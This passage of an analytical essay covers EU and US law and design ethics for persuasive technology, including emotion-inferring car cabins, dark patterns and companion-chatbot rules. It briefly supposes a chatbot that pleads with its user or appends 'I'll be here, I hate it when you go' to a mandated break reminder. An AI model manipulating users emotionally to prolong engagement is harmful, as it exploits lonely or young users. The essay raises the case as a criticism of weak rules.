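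The harm condition therefore seems right for a ban with such heavy fines, but it leaves a need for a lighter duty to tell people what is influencing them. Article 50(3) of the Act creates such a duty for emotion recognition, requiring whoever deploys a system to inform the people exposed to it. But the Act does not count someone who uses a system for private purposes as a deployer. A haulage firm would have to tell its drivers about a calming cabin. The owner of a family car is a private user, and the carmaker is a deployer only if it runs the feature itself, for instance as an online service. The private buyer may thus have no right under this rule to be told about the light.

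### Tired drivers and angry drivers

Article 5(1)(f) is stricter. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if nobody suffers harm or changes what they do. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science of inferring emotions, and the European Commission adds that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse.

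The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or way of typing. It applies to software that judges a lorry driver's mood from his tone of voice, but not from the words of his text messages. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly and expressly includes cars.

The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban therefore does not apply to a camera that detects a lorry driver's drooping eyelids, and the camera does not need the safety exception. Anger is an emotion, and a supplier cannot avoid the ban by saying that its software detects an "angry attitude". The software may record that a driver is frowning, but it may not infer from the frown that he is angry.

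A firm that wanted to detect anger in its drivers would have to rely on the exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly:

- Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or damage to the cargo does not count.
- The use must be strictly necessary, and limited in time and in the number of people it covers.
- The firm must ask whether something less intrusive would do the same job.
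- It may not use the data for anything else, such as judging a driver's performance.

Employers may not monitor stress generally, but the Commission would let them measure stress or lack of concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machines. A 40-tonne lorry is arguably such a machine, and an enraged driver endangers everyone nearby. The firm would have difficulty showing that the monitoring is necessary, because an alert for following too closely would be less intrusive. On present evidence, a calming cabin that ran all day in every lorry would probably be illegal.

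| What the camera infers | Lorry driver at work | Driver of a private car |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Eyes off the road | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Anger | Banned unless strictly necessary for safety | Legal, but the Act treats the system as high-risk |
| General stress or mood | Banned | Legal, but the Act treats the system as high-risk |

High-risk systems have to meet further requirements before they go on sale, and Article 5(1)(a) still applies to them if they manipulate people harmfully.

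An EU directive on platform work gives further protection to drivers who work through an app. It forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state through automated monitoring, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to bring it into national law. A delivery company gains no exemption by calling its drivers self-employed, because the Commission interprets "workplace" to include self-employment.

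### The Digital Fairness Act

Consumers may soon have broader protection that applies whether or not a system uses AI. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Digitalregeln* that Parliament and the Council must now negotiate the text before it can become law, on a timetable that would make it fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

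Article 10(1) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply to every trader with an online interface, while a similarly worded rule already in the Digital Services Act binds only online platforms. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for infringements that spread across the Union.

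That wording mentions neither significant harm nor bad intent. An inflated browser warning that the AI Act does not prohibit is likely to deceive consumers, and Article 10(1) makes no exception for a good cause. The phrase "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour" suggests that a deception must relate to some economic choice. That is easy to show if the warning steers people away from a rival's download. If it turns them away from a hobbyist's page, a court might have to decide whether they faced any economic choice. It would probably not matter that browsers are free, because the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

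The proposal adds a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Dark patterns are interface designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission could lengthen the blacklist without new legislation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

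Taken out of context, the last of these describes a belt chime, which prompts a driver every few seconds after he has decided not to buckle up. The difference lies in what is requested. The proposal covers business-to-consumer commercial practices, and a belt chime does not try to sell the driver anything. If the car prompted him at every start to reconsider sharing his driving data, as a maker with GM's interests might want, that would be much closer to the blacklisted practice. The carmaker could not defend the request on the grounds that it appears beside the tyre-pressure warning.

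Rules that cover only traders' dealings with consumers exclude many of the people who use safety-critical interfaces. Nurses who program infusion pumps, airline pilots and lorry drivers in their employers' cabs are not consumers, and a highway agency that displays death counts is not selling anything. European law would therefore protect a lorry driver less than a private motorist against a misleading screen, though more against a camera that reads the driver's mood.

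Article 17 would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure excludes respondents who wanted no action, but an off switch still falls short of what most supporters of action preferred.

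An off switch is also a weak remedy for a companion chatbot that pleads with its user, since he is unlikely to want to use the switch when he needs it. The proposal's test of vulnerability may not help him, because it refers to misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable, whatever their age or health, but ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough to meet the test.

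### Laws that require influence

Governments also require companies to influence people. Examples include the rules on seat-belt reminders and speed assistance, and the EU's distraction warnings, which have been compulsory in all new cars since July 2026. Distraction warnings fit easily with the bans because they respond to where a driver looks and don't infer his feelings. In a lorry, the same camera may therefore track the driver's gaze, as the law requires, and also be capable of inferring his feelings, which the law almost always forbids.

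The General Safety Regulation of 2019, which introduced these warnings, also limits how carmakers may use them. The regulation already required a separate system that warns drowsy drivers. Because one lapse can set off both systems, carmakers must design them so that they do not prompt the driver separately at the same time or in a confusing way. This gives drivers limited protection against alarm fatigue, since the rule does not cover other chimes, lane alerts or speed warnings. Carmakers may not share the data from these systems with anyone else and must delete them immediately after processing.

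American states have begun to impose similar rules on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a crisis protocol for all users. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break every three hours and repeat that it is not human.

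These duties are open and ask little of users, so they raise few of the objections to hidden nudges, but they may also achieve little. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night never sees the reminder, and one who does see it can dismiss it. An earlier draft of the Californian bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards, which keep people coming back much as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law prompts users to leave the chat but does not make companies address these rewards.

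The companies also write the messages themselves. A company could have its chatbot add "I'll be here, I hate it when you go" to the suggestion of a break and argue that it had given the required notice. California would learn little about the effects of such messages from the figures it collects. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many of those users reached one.

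## What limits should designers observe?

The law leaves many decisions to interface designers. California lets chatbot companies word their own break reminders, and the EU's AI Act permits covert influence as long as nobody is likely to suffer serious harm. Designers who want stricter limits can start with the eight principles that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published in 1999.

### The principles of 1999

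Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander judge persuasion by its motive, method and outcome. They distinguish motive from intent. For example, three people may all intend to get a stranger to eat more fruit, but one wants to improve the stranger's health, one wants to sell produce from the family farm, and one hopes he will eat a bad piece and fall ill. They hold a device's makers and buyers responsible for its persuasion, along with the user, who still makes the choice. The last column of the table applies their principles to safety devices.

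| Subject | Principle | A safety device that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Do not aim at an outcome that would be unethical without the technology | A dashboard game that rewards fast cornering |
| Motive | Do not act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion | A driving score that the maker runs in order to sell it to insurers |
| Side effects | Take responsibility for every outcome you could reasonably predict | An alarm so sudden that drivers swerve |
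| Privacy | Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own | A cabin camera that the engineers would not accept in their own cars |
| Third parties | Examine closely any technology that passes on personal information | A drowsiness alert that reports to the driver's employer |
| Disclosure | Disclose motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal | A light that responds to a frown without the driver's knowledge |
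| Accuracy | Do not misinform | An inflated browser warning |
| The golden principle | Do not persuade people of anything you would not consent to be persuaded of yourself | A nightly "drive safely" message from a maker whose own staff refuse to have it |

The principle on side effects depends on what counts as reasonably predictable. If the stranger dies because he has a rare allergy to kumquats, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander do not blame the person who persuaded him to eat one, but they would if the allergy were common. They add that reasonable prediction requires a lot of user testing, so a designer cannot claim ignorance of an effect that a trial would have shown. Texas officials had some excuse in 2012, when there was little evidence that displaying death counts could cause crashes, but a state that displays them today has much less.

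The golden principle has two weaknesses. It covers what people are persuaded of but not how, so an engineer who would be happy to be persuaded to drive calmly could install a hidden light to calm other drivers without breaking it. It also lets designers judge by their own preferences, so one who doesn't mind noise may think an endless chime is fine. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander support the principle with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. In their version, the person choosing doesn't know whether she will be persuading or persuaded. For a safety device, she should also imagine that she might be a pedestrian, or a driver whose face the software misreads.

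### The exception for secrecy

Only the disclosure principle has an explicit exception. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander made this exception because people who know that a device is designed to persuade them may resist, which could weaken persuasion that does good.

As worded, the exception favours the most objectionable methods. It allows secrecy for a technique that works only on people who don't know about it, while the maker of a belt reminder, which works even on drivers who know its purpose, has to disclose that purpose. The words "otherwise ethical goal" also set a condition only on the goal, but people mostly object to the method, and few object to calmer driving or fewer stolen passwords. Finally, the designer, who benefits from secrecy, decides whether disclosure would do too much damage.

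In most experiments, disclosed defaults worked about as well as hidden ones, so a designer who claims an exception for hidden influence should at least have tested an open version. Even when secrecy is justified, the secret can be small, such as the timing of an alcohol interlock's later tests. A narrower exception would let designers withhold a detail of a particular use, provided the user knows the type of influence, its purpose and how to refuse it, and an independent person knows what was withheld.

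Designers may also fail to disclose an influence because they think of it as information. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes persuading from informing mainly by the communicator's intention and by whether the message pushes people in one direction. By that standard, a carmaker that displays a true figure about night-time crashes is persuading the driver if it chose the figure to get her off the road. This can be good, but she should know about it, because otherwise she may assume the selected figure is representative.

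### Persuasion that users can answer

In *Moralische Maschinen?*, Spahn (2011) looks for limits in discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that derives moral rules from what people implicitly claim whenever they communicate. Spahn treats a blinking belt light as a message because it means something like "put on your seat belt". Under Habermas's four claims, the message should be understandable, true, sincere and appropriate to the situation.

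A driver has to understand a signal at once, but a simpler signal is also less precise and easier to misread. To be truthful, an electricity meter must show real consumption, even though an exaggerated figure would probably save more energy. Numbers are easier to check than praise. If an animated character responds to someone's energy use with "Super!", the user cannot tell what counts as super or who decided it. Machines cannot be sincere, so Spahn applies the requirement of sincerity to the designer and the company, whom the user must be able to trust to act in her interest. Appropriateness concerns whether to leave people alone, persuade them or compel them, and Spahn doubts that any general rule will settle that choice.

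One objection is that discourse ethics concerns people who exchange reasons, and most persuasive devices offer none. A chime or a scent contains no argument to accept or reject, and Spahn leaves open whether such devices communicate only in a metaphorical sense. The objection is fair, but the four claims are still useful. If a driver cannot recognise the softened cabin light as a message, it is reasonable to object that the light fails the requirement of being understandable.

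Persuasion between people usually goes both ways, but a user cannot persuade a device. Spahn discusses three remedies. Designers can try to anticipate users' values, which is demanding, or involve users in the design, which costs more. They can also let users switch the persuasion off, ignore it, or set how often and how insistently it reminds them. Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, favour adjustable devices partly because users can test them as they test other people, by saying what they want and seeing whether the device adapts.

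Nickel and Spahn want the device to adapt to what the driver values. An adaptive nudge only changes its method to get the same result, as when a car learns which voice a driver obeys. If every setting is meant to produce the same behaviour, the driver can choose only how the car persuades her.

### Rules from health care

In *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), interface researchers and legal scholars jointly analysed the design of a chatbot that helps people recover at home after a stroke. They set out six principles for messages that encourage patients to exercise and take their medicine, and illustrated each with an acceptable message and a manipulative counterpart.

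| Principle | Acceptable message | Manipulative twin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Asks whether the patient wants to do her hand exercises now or later | Tells her to start now or her recovery will fail |
| Transparency | Explains that the reminder comes from her rehabilitation plan | Tells her to exercise now and gives no reason |
| Truthfulness | Says that today's questionnaire will help to track her recovery | Invents a figure, that 90% of patients like her never skip their exercises |
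| Proportionality | Says that the medicine supports recovery | Says that the medicine will prevent any further stroke |
| Vulnerability | Suggests a shorter session if she is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing her family |
| The user's goals | Reminds her of the daily walk she chose as a goal | Tells her that she should be walking 10,000 steps |

Designers can test any message the same way, by writing a manipulative version and checking how much the two differ. The examples are easy to tell apart because they are extreme cases, and most real messages fall between them. "Most people who do these exercises regain some movement" may be true and still be used to pressure a patient who is too tired. The manipulative version of the transparency example is also fairly harmless, since physiotherapists routinely tell patients to do their exercises without explaining why each time.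 Marsfeldt and colleagues label the table as though the AI Act would ban every manipulative version. That goes too far, because the Act bans manipulation only when significant harm is likely, and they say themselves that context matters.

Shang and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on healthcare nudges and counted the problems they discussed. Twenty-two discussed autonomy, four consent and transparency, two fairness, and only one unintended harm. Designers of safety devices need more discussion of unintended harm than this. Drivers were free to ignore the death counts on Texas highway signs, but the signs still appear to have caused crashes. Most of the 23 papers were also conceptual, so they offer little evidence of how nudges affect patients.

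Shang and colleagues recommend more than most of those papers do, including independent oversight and checks on whether a nudge burdens some groups more than others. They also suggest sunset clauses for strongly influential defaults, so that a default ends on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it. A similar clause for road signs would have required Texas officials to review the death counts on their signs after a few years.

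### Where the frameworks conflict

Under all the frameworks, messages must be true and the influence should benefit the person it targets. None would allow the inflated warning, even though it may protect people. The frameworks differ on what to do when two good aims conflict.

Disclosure can conflict with effectiveness. Shang and colleagues make transparency a condition of an ethical nudge, while Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allow exceptions. Marsfeldt and colleagues describe a case in which openness could lead to deaths. Health questionnaires for stroke patients may ask about thoughts of self-harm, and a chatbot that receives a worrying answer could automatically alert a clinician. If patients know this, some may hide such thoughts because they fear stigma or forced treatment, and others may report them so that they are seen sooner. If they don't know, the chatbot passes on something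 they may have thought was private. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest asking for the patient's consent before sending the alert. Some patients in danger will refuse, but secret alerts would not protect everyone for long either, since patients who found out might stop answering honestly.

Respect for choice can conflict with the safety of other people. *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies* proposes tools that help people resist manipulative design. The tools may help users to reflect but must not require any particular behaviour, even if a user then decides to accept a digital risk. This is a good rule for privacy settings, where the user bears most of the risk, but a bad one for a driver doing 70 km/h past a school, who might reflect and still not slow down. DataEthics.eu's *Ethical design nudging supports autonomy and transparency* also deals with privacy,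 but it asks designers to consider everyone a nudge affects, which suits roads better.

Shang and colleagues also found that researchers prefer nudges that prompt reflection to ones that work automatically, especially in clinics. That preference suits a patient choosing a treatment better than a driver who must react quickly when the lorry ahead brakes.

The user's goals can also conflict with the public's. Marsfeldt and colleagues tell designers to support the goals users have stated. Nickel and Spahn want a device to adapt to its user's values while still pursuing "the desired social value", which is hard when a driver's goal is to get home as fast as possible. Spahn points to a solution in discourse ethics, whose supporters can accept compulsion if people have agreed to it through a rational process, such as legislation in a democratic parliament. A carmaker could then press drivers to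 keep to the speed limit, because the public has decided it, but not to follow the company's own idea of prudent driving. This doesn't settle what to do about dangers the public has made no rule about. Traffic laws generally forbid what angry drivers do, such as tailgating, but not anger itself, so a carmaker that wants to calm drivers has no public decision to rely on.

### Reviewing the calming cabin

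An angry driver can endanger other people, so a carmaker may do more to influence him than to influence an unbelted driver who risks only himself, but only while the angry driver is driving dangerously. Many people drive adequately when they are angry, and the cabin light still responds to their faces.

The simulator studies have conflicting results on whether such lights help or harm driving, and untested claims are common in this field. According to the review *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, 60% of the studies it covered had not gone beyond the concept stage, and none had assessed long-term effects. A carmaker could test its light by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, then comparing how closely the two halves follow other cars and how well they keep to their lane.

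The alert for following too closely is a weaker measure, and it does not require guessing how the driver feels. It also lets the driver decide how to respond. Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat such decisions, for example whether to overtake or how fast to go, as part of the driver's autonomy.

The camera can detect that a driver is angry, but not whether his attention has left the road. When calm does not suit the situation, this weakens the carmaker's best defence of the light, which is that it returns his attention to the road.

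The carmaker does not tell the driver about the light in the original cabin. It cannot use the exception for secrecy, because the open alert serves the same goal. The carmaker should therefore tell the driver about the light at setup, during use and after the trip.

Once the driver knows about the light, he needs a control that he can reach without searching through menus, and if he refuses the light, it has to stay off. Botes (2022) argues in *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* that respect for people's autonomy has to continue over time because their beliefs and circumstances change, so ticking a box once at the dealership is not enough. The car could ask again after a month, when the driver has some experience of the light, but it should not keep asking someone who has said no. The light also needs to be off by default for anyone who borrows the car.

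Botes regards influence as clearly unethical when a person has too little information, cannot decide well at that moment, and faces a technique aimed at that weakness. The original cabin comes close to this, since it watches for moments when an uninformed driver is upset. However, its maker wants to calm him rather than sell him something while he is upset. That difference matters, but it depends on the maker's motive staying the same.

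Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's distinction between "little sister" and "big brother" technology helps designers decide what data may leave the car. A sink that tells a child to turn off the tap is little sister technology, because the information goes only to the child. A sink that reports to a restaurant owner which employees washed their hands is big brother technology. Cabin monitoring counts as little sister technology only if its readings stay in the car and are deleted at the end of the trip.

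The engineers who built the light want it to work, so they should not be its only judges. An outside auditor needs to see the finished product, the versions the company rejected and the measure it used to choose between them, because these show whether the team wanted fewer crashes or more satisfied customers. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also count the public's influence over transport policy as part of autonomy, so the auditor should publish enough information for pedestrians as well as drivers to object.

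### A redesign and its price

| | Original cabin | Redesigned cabin |
|---|---|---|
| When the light changes | Whenever the software detects anger | Only for drivers who have asked for this, or who switch it on themselves |
| Dangerous driving | No separate response | An audible alert when the car follows another too closely |
| What the driver knows | Nothing | The purpose and method at setup, an icon during use, and a report afterwards |
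| Refusing | Impossible in practice | One touch, which lasts until the driver changes her mind |
| Data | The maker decides | Stay in the car until the trip ends |
| Lorries and other vehicles used for work | Same as private cars | No detection of anger |
| Review | None | An outside audit, and an end date for the feature unless trials support it |

If the original light works, the redesign will allow some crashes that the original would have prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million cars have 2,000 injury crashes a year, that angry drivers cause 200 of them, and that the automatic light prevents a tenth of those, or 20. If 30% of drivers ask for the light and they are typical, it prevents only six, so the redesign allows 14 more injury crashes a year. The new alert does not make up for this, because the maker could have fitted it to the original cabin too. The increase may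 be larger, since the angriest drivers may be the least likely to ask for help. Asking every buyer to answer yes or no, with nothing ticked in advance, might raise the share to 60% and cut the increase to eight.

The redesign gives up no benefit if the light has no effect, and it protects most drivers if the light makes them wander in their lanes. Crash statistics will not show which of these is true any time soon. Preventing 20 crashes in 2,000 is a 1% difference. By the same calculation that gave 80,000 crashes for a 1.4% difference, detecting it would take about 157,000 crashes in each group, or a year of driving by 78 million cars in each. Requiring crash evidence before allowing the light would therefore ban it permanently in practice. A fairer condition is that drivers in a randomised trial follow less closely with the light and keep to their lanes at least as well as without it, with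 crash data pooled from several makers later.

If such evidence appeared, 14 crashes would be a serious argument for giving everyone the automatic light. A regulator could then propose it openly, as the European Union did with speed assistance, and drivers could object. Until then, the redesign may be less safe, but it lets drivers control whether the car reads and changes their mood.

### Do checklists excuse what they review?

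A review like this one can make a product look better than it is, because a company can show regulators and customers that it answered every question even if its answers are weak. The review is also based on the assumption that there will be some kind of calming cabin, so nobody has to ask whether a car should read faces at all. And because reviewers consider one question at a time, they can pass a design whose intrusions are each tolerable but too much in combination.

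Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander are open to this objection because they suggest treating their principles as risk factors, so that the ethical risk rises as a designer violates more of them. A browser warning that broke only the accuracy principle would then look low-risk. *Algorithmic seduction*, a paper on AI in marketing, warns against relying on formal compliance alone. It proposes asking whether people can still notice an influence, resist it and revise their decisions, which a signed consent form does not show.

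The objection is right about checklists that a design cannot fail. Designers can reduce the problem by making some answers decisive, so that a design fails if it gives a false message or secretly sells data, however well it does elsewhere. They can also begin by asking whether to build the product at all. Marsfeldt and colleagues similarly question whether every health chatbot should aim for clinical use, and point out that an ordinary phone alarm can remind patients to take their medicine. Abandoning checklists would leave the decision to the unaided judgement of people who believe in the product.

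If a company's reviewers have approved 40 features and rejected none, their checklist probably has no effect, although designers may have dropped their worst ideas before submitting them. The company can clear this up by showing its auditor a record of which features designers abandoned and why.
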